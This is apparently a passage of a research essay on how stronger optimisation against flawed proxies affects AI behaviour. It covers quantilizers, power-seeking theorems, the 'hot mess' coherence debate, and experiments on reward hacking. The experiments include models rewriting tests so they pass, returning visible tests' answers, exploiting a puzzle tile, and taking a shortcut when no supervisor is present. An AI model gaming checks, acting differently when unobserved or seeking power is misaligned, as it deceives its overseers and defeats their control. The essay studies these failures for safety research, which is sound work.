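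The derivation assumes that anything the score omits can only do harm. Suppose instead that half of all actions have a hidden value of +1,000 and the other half −1,000. The baseline's average hidden value is zero, but a quantilizer that chooses from the top-scoring half might take only actions with a hidden value of −1,000. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden values have no limit in either direction, only copying the baseline exactly gives any guarantee. It describes this as the right model for a fully general, autonomous task.

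Even where the bound holds, lowering q can make the guaranteed result worse. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the baseline's expected hidden harm is 0.01 in the same units. The average score is then 1 − q/2, and the expected hidden harm is at most 0.01/q. Copying the baseline (q = 1) guarantees an average result, score minus harm, of at least 0.49. The guarantee peaks at 0.86 when q is about 14%, and falls slightly below zero when q is 1%.

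### Stopping at good enough

A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Stuart Armstrong, 2011) argues that if a satisficer can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may be an easy way to reach that threshold. A maximiser gets at least as much expected utility as a satisficer in the same position, unless others punish it for being a maximiser. Armstrong was disputing the idea that satisficers are safer because they have no reason to get as much utility as possible.

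A commenter gave the example of Sally, a satisficer on a game show who wants an expected 9 paperclips. She gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she can get 10 by refusing them. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and get 10, which raises the expected number to 9, so Sally can reach her target only by rewriting herself.

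Other readers replied that Sally could choose a complete strategy, including the refusal, before the toss, and then would not need to rewrite herself. Armstrong accepted this, but the point supports his case as much as it weakens it, because Sally would still behave like a maximiser.

Another reply was that a proper satisficer has a utility function that stops rising at 9 paperclips. This rules out some wild gambles. A one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10 paperclips, so a satisficer with a target of 9 could accept it. If anything above 9 counts as 9, the gamble is worth almost nothing. But an agent with this capped utility function is still a maximiser. It always gains by becoming slightly surer that it has 9 paperclips, so it might count them over and over.

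Armstrong's argument is weaker when the satisficer has many ways to reach its threshold. The definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which acceptable option it takes, so it could become a maximiser but isn't necessarily likely to. A more practical worry from the comments is that a satisficer might build a maximiser to do the work, and that machine would keep making paperclips after the satisficer had enough.

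A satisficer could choose among the acceptable options by sampling from a trusted baseline, which would make it a quantilizer. If 1% of baseline actions reach the threshold, the quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely as the baseline to take any given action. If only one in a million does, that limit rises to a million, so a demanding threshold removes most of the protection. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the baseline. If people would do so once in a million decisions, a 1% quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000.

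*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes an agent that tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target, so overshooting is as bad as falling short. But a target for the expected value doesn't by itself rule out gambles, since an even chance of 0 or 18 paperclips meets a target of 9 exactly.

### Choosers that aren't optimal but still keep their options open

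Satisficers and quantilizers might still seek power, meaning a position from which many outcomes remain possible. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that this tendency doesn't require maximisation. In their example, Pac-Man can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximiser chooses death in the two where it has the highest utility and survives in the other four.

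The table shows how often other choosers favour survival. A Boltzmann chooser's power is the k from the Boltzmann optimiser, and the satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

| Chooser | Survival likelier | Equally likely | Death likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 4 of 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Minimiser, which takes the lowest utility | 4 of 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann chooser with power 1 | 4 of 6 | 0 | 2 |
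| Satisficer | 2 of 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Boltzmann chooser with power 0.01 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Random chooser | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 |

Turner and Tadepalli's general condition is retargetability. Suppose that whenever a chooser's settings make it favour death, n rearrangements of those settings make it favour survival, and no two settings that favour death share any of these rearrangements. Then among all the rearrangements of any given settings, at least n times as many make the chooser favour survival as make it favour death. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2, because one can swap the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's. They prove that the result holds for satisficers, best-of-n, quantilizers and any other chooser that considers only its options' expected utilities.

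Some weak systems aren't retargetable. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning program DQN explores so poorly that it never leaves the first room, no matter how the game's items are rewarded. Suppose a better program can reach three more rooms and find a sword there. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword makes it leave. So a system won't seek outcomes it can't reach, but it may still tend to keep its options open if its only weakness is that it doesn't require the best outcome.

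### Why the power-seeking theorem is not a forecast

The bottom rows of the table show that the result can imply little about a particular chooser. A random chooser survives two-thirds of the time because two of the three outcomes involve survival. It isn't seeking anything, and it would be just as likely to survive without any utilities.

"Most" in the theorem also refers to a count of rearrangements. Developers don't shuffle rewards at random, so the share of rearrangements that favour power isn't the probability that a real system will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli note that their results don't prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world, and that some systems may not be retargetable. They also warn that a reward function may not describe what a trained system pursues. They forecast that advanced training will tend to produce power-seeking agents, but this forecast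 assumes that different rewards would give a capable system different internal goals, which they call speculation.

For best-of-n and quantilizers, the proof assumes a baseline in which every outcome is equally likely. It doesn't cover a baseline of human behaviour, in which hardly anyone resists being stopped. With that baseline, the 1/q bound means that a quantilizer would resist at most 1/q times as often as people do. The theorem is a good reason not to infer that a system is safe just because it doesn't maximise, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular system will seek power.

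### When weakness lasts

A limit is most likely to last if the system can't change it and if it covers anything the system builds. A quantilizer that only chooses essays can't change its own q. One that chooses computer commands could choose a command that removes its limit, but it is protected by the fact that people rarely choose such commands in the baseline. A satisficer with no baseline lacks that protection, so whether it stays weak depends on which acceptable option it happens to take.

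People can also cancel a limit without changing the system. If a teacher runs the 1% quantilizer 100 times and keeps the essay with the highest score, the result is nonsense more than 99.9% of the time. Each run stays within the bound, but the two rounds of selection together can make an essay up to 10,000 times as likely as under the baseline. The guarantee holds only if the developers limit all the selection between the baseline and the final result.

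Weakness that comes from inability, like DQN's, lasts only until someone improves the method, and researchers try to do so because the same weakness stops the system from doing useful work. Deliberate limits face similar pressure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that making agents optimise less strongly would not be cost-effective, because it restricts their planning and execution in everything they do. A company that lowers q from 1% to 0.1% gets higher scores immediately, while the extra risk may not show up for years.

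The same paper is more favourable to limiting how far ahead a system plans. Developers do this by training the system only on outcomes within a set time, so it gets no reward for elaborate long-term schemes but can still do well on short tasks. The paper cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this method, combined with approval from an overseer, avoided multi-step reward hacking. Developers have less reason to remove a limit that barely reduces a system's usefulness, but this one would make a system much less useful for tasks whose results take months to appear.

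## Training experiments that raise strength step by step

Researchers have raised an optimiser's strength in small steps in simulations and with small language models, where they can measure the true goal as well as the proxy. Most of these experiments change only the optimiser's strength, so researchers can attribute a fall in the true score to the extra strength.

### Nine flawed rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), an early study of this kind, used reinforcement learning to train programs on four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting social distancing rules in an epidemic, playing the video game *Riverraid* and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. The researchers wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these tasks and also recorded a true reward, which the programs never received.

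They defined an optimiser's strength as the range of policies it can effectively search. A larger neural network can represent more policies, and longer training gives it more time to find them. More precise actions and better observations also widen the range. In the main experiment, they varied the network's size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True reward as the network grew |
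|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Did not fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Fell suddenly |
| Traffic | Rewards high average speed instead of short journeys | Fell suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Fell suddenly |
| Epidemic | Gives too little weight to health | Did not fall |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Fell suddenly |
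| *Riverraid* | Gives too little weight to smooth flying | Did not fall |
| *Riverraid* | Rewards survival and penalises shooting, instead of counting points | Did not fall |
| Diabetes | Counts the health risk but not the cost of treatment | Fell without a sudden change |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those it fell sharply at a certain network size, because the program switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

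In one of these cases, self-driving cars join a motorway from a slip road. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Programs with small networks merged the self-driving cars into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Programs with larger networks stopped the self-driving cars on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway never had to brake.

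An example with invented numbers shows why this scores well. Suppose there are 19 cars on a 600-metre stretch of motorway and one on the slip road. If the last car merges, all 20 travel at 25 metres per second and take 24 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 30 metres per second and take 20 seconds, while the stopped car waits for 270 seconds. Stopping it raises the average speed from 25 to 28.5 metres per second, but also raises the average journey time from 24 to 32.5 seconds. A program can raise its score this way only after it discovers that the car can stop on the slip road.

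In the epidemic, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, before many patients were in intensive care. This kept both illness and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the public might resent strict rules when few people seem to be ill, and the proxy did not measure that resentment.

Whether the true reward fell is more debatable in the diabetes case. The larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the treatment costs a patient more overall if preventing one visit takes more than about 4,200 extra units. Pan and colleagues found that it did cost more. A patient who struggles to pay would be worse off, but a richer patient might prefer the larger networks' treatment, so the answer depends on whose goal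 one takes as the true one.

Extra strength was harmless in the other four cases. In *Riverraid*, for example, the proxy gave rewards for survival and for shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also earned them points for passing checkpoints. Some programs, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running.

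These results apply only to network size. When Pan and colleagues trained a program for longer on the *Riverraid* proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying, the true reward rose and then fell. So a proxy that withstands one kind of extra strength can fail under another. In the traffic task, more precise control lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward roughly unchanged, so someone who judged the program's strength by its proxy score would have seen little change.

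The researchers chose the flaws themselves, so five out of nine doesn't estimate how often proxies fail. They also checked whether their proxies were simply bad ones. In most of the cases they examined, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, even in some where the true reward fell. The exception was the motorway case, where the correlation was negative. A designer could have found that flaw by comparing speeds and journey times over a few dozen runs, so the case is weaker evidence that proxies that look sound can fail.

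### Where the true score peaks

Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in language models, with far more points along the curve. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) instead. Its score, which they call the gold score, served as the true goal. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

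They found that two formulas fit the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one. R is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores and is zero for the original model. α sets how much R would rise per unit of d if the gain did not shrink, and β sets how quickly the gain shrinks as d grows. Both α and β depend on the method and the proxy.

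Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the score returns to its starting value. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the score peaks at d = 2, one standard deviation above its starting value. That distance is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about the best of 150 answers. The whole gain disappears at 16 nats, which would take the best of about 24 million answers.

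For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is three times β, the peak is at a distance of 7.4, or about 55 nats. The formula can't be right very close to the original model, because it gives the curve an infinite slope there.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results with n up to 1,000. They then ran an experiment with n up to 60,000, and the formula fitted the new results well. This is good evidence that researchers can forecast the decline within a single set-up.

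They suggest that α reflects ordinary noise in the proxy, and that β reflects the proxy's errors on answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, a proxy trained only on fairly short answers might learn that longer is better, and then overrate extremely long ones. With only normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising, so the fall needs an explanation of this kind, but the experiment doesn't directly test this one.

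Larger proxies slowed the decline. β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. In the best-of-n example, halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there. The KL divergence at the peak rises from 4 to 16 nats, so the number of answers that can be sampled before the decline begins rises from 150 to about 24 million.

When the model writing the answers had 6 billion parameters, it gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since its answers were better to begin with. But the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. This seems to conflict with the traffic results, where larger networks did more damage. A likely reason for the difference is that a larger traffic network could carry out policies that a small one could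 not, whereas both language models could already produce the kinds of answer that the proxy overrated. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, though, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

### How much the proxy has learned

A proxy also improves with more examples of the true goal. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. More comparisons raised the gold score and delayed its fall, but they found no simple formula for the effect.

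Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for one with newer and larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on up to 300,000 comparisons, used it to choose among n answers to each of 128 test prompts, with n as high as 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

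That peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation between training runs. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the difference is too small to choose between the two formulas from those runs. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57%, so those runs rule it out.

A mathematical model led Aouad and colleagues to this formula. In the model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all possible responses suits any given prompt. If K is the KL divergence in nats that the optimiser may use, then:

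gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

The optimiser's strength and the data each limit the gain. Suppose p is 1%. With 600 comparisons, the data term is 2.6 nats, so no method can gain more than 2.3 standard deviations, and choosing the best of more than about 34 answers can't raise that limit. With 500 times as many comparisons (300,000), the term is 8.7 nats, which justifies choosing among up to about 16,000 answers, but the limit less than doubles, to 4.2 standard deviations.

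This bound applies to the best possible use of the data, so a particular proxy may start to do harm much earlier. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar experiments in which reward hacking was worse when the proxy learned from fewer examples or when some of the labels were wrong. In some cases, even the weakest best-of-n selection lowered the true reward.

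### Stopping before the fall

If the true reward rises and then falls during training, stopping near the peak could avoid the loss. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues worked out when to stop without seeing the true reward. They first measured how common the fall is in small decision problems, such as crossing a grid or moving through a branching tree. For each problem they drew a true reward at random and mixed it with a second random reward in varying proportions to make ten proxies. As they raised the optimisation pressure, the true reward dropped below an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is weak evidence of the rate in real systems.

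Their explanation is geometric. A policy's expected reward depends only on how often it takes each action in each situation. With these frequencies as coordinates, the possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. Training moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. While that direction is less than 90° from the direction of the true reward, the true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a side of the shape, it can only continue along that side, which may lower the true reward.

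Suppose a shop robot chooses how often to tidy the shelves (x) and how often to interrupt customers with offers (y), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The owner's true reward is x − 0.5y, but the proxy is x + 0.2y because the offers bring in a few sales. Both x and y start at 0.5. The robot raises the proxy fastest by increasing x five times as fast as y, so x reaches its maximum of 1 when y is 0.6, and the true reward has risen from 0.25 to 0.70. After that, the robot can raise the proxy only by interrupting customers more often, and by the time y reaches 1, the true reward has fallen to 0.50.

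The proxy rises much more slowly once the robot can change only y, and Karwowski and colleagues use this warning sign as the basis for a stopping rule. The designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its gain in the best direction. In the shop, the angle is 38° and the best direction gains 1.02 per unit, so the cut-off is 0.63. The gain drops to 0.2 when x reaches its limit, so training stops there, at the highest true reward on the robot's path.

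In the experiments, this rule prevented the fall every time, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the problem. In the shop example, if the owner liked the offers and the true reward were x + 0.5y, continuing would have raised it from 1.3 to 1.5, but an owner who knew only that the angle was at most 38° would have stopped at the same point. The guarantee also depends on the limit being right. If θ is too small, the rule can stop too late, and the reward can fall as far as it would with no rule.

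Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model is a more common precaution. When Gao and colleagues tried it with reinforcement learning, the penalty made training settle earlier but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also calculated that splitting training into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, would raise the final score by β × d × ln k if every round behaved like the first, but they did not test this.

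### Larger models that kept the exploit

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, varied the amount of training and the size of the model. They rewrote the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, as text that a language model can read. In some of the puzzles, the agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures how well it does what the designers wanted. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, all four did badly and no gap had appeared between the two rewards.

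In the Boat Race puzzle, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track and earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth over one tile. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, this earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, completed laps without any training on the puzzle and earned an observed reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48. Since the observed reward is nearly the same for both behaviours, optimising it harder does little to move a model from the exploit to completing laps.

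In the Absent Supervisor puzzle, a shortcut crosses a tile that brings a punishment only if a supervisor is present. The designers want the agent to avoid the shortcut even when the supervisor is absent. The hidden reward stayed near zero in the two smallest models, but reached about 10 in two of the three runs with 7 billion parameters and about 25 with 14 billion. The observed reward was about 25 with 7 billion parameters and about 40 with 14 billion. Çağatan and Zhao emphasise that all four sizes used the shortcut. However, the largest model came closest to what the designers wanted. The result is evidence that extra size doesn't remove an exploit, and there is no sign that size made things worse.

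They blame too little exploration. The training method compares four attempts at a time and makes the better ones more likely. If one attempt in a thousand would complete a lap, only 0.4% of groups contain one that does, while the exploit turns up at once and training reinforces it. In Absent Supervisor, prompts that encouraged the model to explore delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it. Neither giving separate credit to each step nor keeping a longer record of past moves helped there.

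Larger models sometimes avoided an ordinary mistake. In a puzzle about crossing an island, the smaller models walked into the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal. This ended the attempt quickly and avoided the small penalty for each further step. One 14-billion-parameter run reached the real goal and scored close to the maximum, but the others did not reliably do so. The largest model's runs on Boat Race and Absent Supervisor ended before training had settled, because of their cost, so its final behaviour there is uncertain.

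### How rare cheating became common

How a model starts out can matter more than its size. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in which they must combine certain numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can be combined as 3 × 5 + 7 to reach 22. Each model can edit two files, one with the problem and its answer and the other with the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original problem. A model can cheat by rewriting the test so that it always passes, or by changing the target to 15 and answering 3 + 5 + 7.

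The researchers first trained eight models directly by reinforcement learning. Only two learned to cheat, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The other six got better at the real puzzle, although they had the same loophole and flawed reward.

The researchers then added a common preparatory step, training the models to imitate a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the roughly 15,600 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these (around 190) had passed by cheating. After imitation training, the models still almost never cheated, but some began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated before, ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero, although it had trained on the same solutions.

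*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes this general pattern, in which optimisation turns a rare error in the original model into a common one. If a model cheated in 1.2% of its attempts, 6.4 bits of selection would be enough to make it cheat every time.

To isolate the effect of the cheating examples, Khalifa and colleagues gave three smaller models 2,000 solutions each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. A higher share made cheating start earlier. One of the models, Llama3.2-3B, eventually reached a cheating rate of about 80% with all three shares. Its rate had stayed below 20% with the original data, even though that data contained about 190 cheats, compared with 100 in the 5% set. The proportion of cheats therefore seems to matter more than their number, at least for small models.

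Removing the cheating examples before the imitation step kept Qwen2.5-7B from cheating throughout the same reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy the researchers tried. The proxy, the model and the reinforcement learning were the same as before, so strength alone can't explain why the model had cheated.

The habit also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the researchers showed the models some of the tests and hid the rest. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B to 38% after both stages of training. The cheating solutions typically returned the visible tests' expected answers instead of solving the problem. Another language model judged which solutions cheated, and its verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with those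 of human readers.

### Applying a threshold to another system

Together, these experiments are good evidence that extra strength can cause the true score to fall. The strength at which the fall begins depends on the proxy's size, its data and what the model could already do, so a threshold found in one experiment doesn't apply to other systems. Developers could try to estimate the threshold for their own system from tests at low strength, but such tests may reveal very little. For example, two graders might both have α = 1 in the best-of-n formula, but β = 0.25 for the first and β = 0.1 for the second. With n = 2 the gains are 0.39 and 0.42 standard deviations, which would be hard to tell apart. Yet the true score peaks at about n = 150 with the first grader and at about n = 200 billion with the second.

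Sudden changes make such forecasts even less reliable. Gao and colleagues found smooth curves partly because of their methods. Each extra candidate in best-of-n changes the probabilities only slightly, and an average over many prompts hides a sharp change in any one of them. A traffic program controls the same junction every time, so a sudden change in its behaviour affects the whole result. Pan and colleagues conclude that extending a visible trend will miss some cases of reward hacking.

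The experiments don't support a general rule that stronger models hack more. Four of the nine flawed rewards did no harm as networks grew, and six of eight models ignored an easy way to cheat. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose a hypothesis to explain why reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable, and call it inevitable when a simple score stands in for complex goals. Their hypothesis may still hold for models far stronger than those tested, which could find exploits that a model with 14 billion parameters can't.

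In real use, developers also lack the exact true score that made the experiments possible. Even the gold model used by Gao and colleagues leaves out the mistakes human judges make, which an optimiser can exploit. The researchers mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

Pan and colleagues therefore tested whether a program could spot a harmful policy without seeing the true reward, by comparing its actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. They measured how often a detector rated a harmful policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one; guessing would score 50%. A detector based on the average difference in actions scored 89% on one traffic task but only 45% on the epidemic task. Another, based on how much the difference varied during a run, scored 88% on the epidemic task but 57% on a different traffic task. Neither detector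 worked well on every task, so developers who don't know what kind of change to expect can't tell which one to trust.

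## Whether stronger models fail consistently or erratically

A strong optimiser with the wrong goal errs consistently in one direction. The traffic programs that Pan and colleagues rewarded for high average speed, for example, kept stopping cars on the slip road. A capable system can also be erratic, deleting the wrong file in one attempt and misreading its instructions in the next. Erratic errors partly cancel out instead of adding up as consistent ones do, but nobody can predict them from a goal. If consistent errors serve a goal, the system may also work around attempts to stop them.

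### The hot mess essay

Many warnings about powerful AI assume that it will pursue its goal consistently. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, questioned this in his 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He hypothesised that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, meaning that a single consistent set of goals explains less of what they do. He observed that humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue inconsistent goals and sabotage their own plans. Language models that misbehave also rarely seem to be following some other goal. Their mistakes are ill-conceived and depend on chance or on small details of the prompt.

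He tested it by surveying 14 people with a background in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them together listed 60 entities: machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. The entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, and this was true within each of three groups: living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models.

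The raters agreed well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted the coherence question differently. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested another explanation for its result. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but look less so because people understand fewer of the crow's actions. A commenter later pointed out that the survey's definition of coherence mixed having one simple goal with not undermining oneself. A thermostat has a simpler goal than Google, but that doesn't mean Google undermines itself.

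A system can also achieve more while becoming less coherent. In the essay, Sohl-Dickstein treats an agent's effective ability as roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it uses coherently. If total ability rises from 100 to 1,000 while the share falls from 50% to 20%, effective ability rises from 50 to 200. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, calls the essay only weak evidence that advanced AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It suggests asking instead how much a system influences its environment.

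### Splitting error into bias and variance

The essay had a footnote that restated the hypothesis in statistical terms, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this into a measurement. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely the answers spread around their own average:

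error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer is 10, and a model answers 13, 15, 13 and 15. The average is 14, so bias² is 16. Each answer is 1 away from the average, so the variance is 1. The error is 17 and the error-incoherence is 1/17, or 6%. Another model answers 7, 15, 7 and 15. Its average is 11, so bias² is 1, and each answer is 4 away from the average, so the variance is 16. The error is again 17, but the error-incoherence is 16/17, or 94%.

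The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects. The tests also included SWE-bench, in which a model fixes bugs in real software, and questions about the model's own attitudes, for instance towards being switched off.

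The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten prompts per question, each with a different set of example questions, and drew three answers with each prompt. The variance therefore includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance. When they drew 100 answers per question from o3-mini, the overall estimates stabilised after about 30.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

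In every task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone might explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the attempts at each question into those longer and shorter than the median. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more erratic.

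Raising the reasoning budget, by contrast, improved results on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Erratic errors are therefore associated with attempts that run unusually long for a particular question, and a larger budget doesn't seem to cause them.

The effect of model size depended on how hard the question was. The researchers grouped questions by how long one Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on each group. Larger models had less bias and less variance in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions, where variance fell faster than bias, but rose on the hardest ones, where variance fell more slowly than bias. It also rose with size on the hardest questions for Google's Gemma 3 models, but not for Meta's Llama 3 models on MMLU. In the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence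 better than model size did.

Averaging several attempts made the errors more consistent. With o4-mini on GPQA, it divided the variance by the number of answers averaged and left the bias unchanged. In the example above, averaging 16 answers would cut the erratic model's variance from 16 to 1 and its error from 17 to 2, but would cut the consistent model's error only from 17 to about 16. Averaging is impractical when a system acts in the world, because people usually can't undo an action and try again.

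### Networks that imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also asked whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue it reliably, or the other way round. They wrote an ordinary optimisation program that moves downhill to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in steps of equal length. The four-dimensional bowl was much steeper in some directions than in others. They recorded 20,000 runs of 4,096 steps each and trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict each step from the current position. The networks processed positions and steps as strings of digits, much as a language model processes words.

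The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters. In the test, each one took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, with its position calculated from its own earlier predictions. The researchers compared the final positions with the true lowest point. The networks always output the most likely next digit, so the variance comes from the different starting points, not from repeating the same attempt.

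Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps for every network. Small networks followed the correct path for a while and then stalled, which kept their variance down. Larger networks followed the path for longer, and extra size reduced bias much faster than it reduced variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it over many steps.

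This experiment directly tests what happens when a network learns to optimise, but in a very favourable case, where the training examples always led to the correct point and no flawed proxy scored better than the true goal. It therefore can't show which objective a network would learn if the training reward were ambiguous or wrong.

### What a share of the error can hide

The paper drew strong criticism on LessWrong, especially from the user RobertM in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case (and the blog post is worse)*. One of his objections is that error-incoherence measures only the share of error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 hardly ever goes wrong, yet nearly all its error counts as incoherent. He saw no reason for that high share to reassure anyone about the system's goals. Conversely, a broken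 model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model. But he thought people would be much better off with the nearly perfect system, because any unwanted goal it pursued would be unlikely to stay the same across its copies or over time. He also said the measure was meant to describe the kind of error a system makes, separately from how often it errs.

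The formula for the programming tasks suggests that the measure doesn't fully separate consistent failures from erratic ones. For each test of the repaired software, the researchers counted a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. If the test passes in a fraction p of the runs, bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p × (1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so the error-incoherence, which is variance's share of that total, is p. A test that fails in 3 runs out of 30 scores 90%, whether the failures come from three unrelated mistakes or from the same mistake each time. An agent that sabotaged its work in the same way in one run out of ten would also score 90%.

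Improvement alone can therefore raise error-incoherence. If a small model always fails a test and a larger one passes it half the time, error-incoherence goes from 0% to 50%. Under one of the scoring rules for multiple-choice questions, the same happens if the model always picks the same option when it is wrong. This effect may explain some of the rise in error-incoherence with model size on the hardest questions, because larger models sometimes solve problems that smaller ones always get wrong.

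Another commenter objected that varied behaviour is sometimes the best strategy. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. This player would score as very incoherent if consistency were measured move by move. The objection would matter for negotiation, games and conflict, where a strong optimiser may have good reason to be unpredictable, but it doesn't affect exam questions with one right answer.

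### Inability and wrong aims

RobertM also objected that a model can make consistent errors without pursuing the wrong goal. The small transformers ended up in the wrong place because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were trying to reach some other point. He concluded that the experiment provides almost no evidence about superintelligent systems with dangerous goals.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that he found the intended distinction confusing. He added that trends measured in small systems have often held for much larger ones, and that he trusts them more than thought experiments. That is a reasonable defence of measuring trends, but it doesn't answer the objection. A trend in how badly networks perform through lack of skill could hold at every size without showing what a skilled system would aim for. The exam questions have the same weakness. A model that gives the same wrong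 answer to a chemistry question 30 times probably has a false belief about chemistry, which is very different from having a goal its developers didn't intend.

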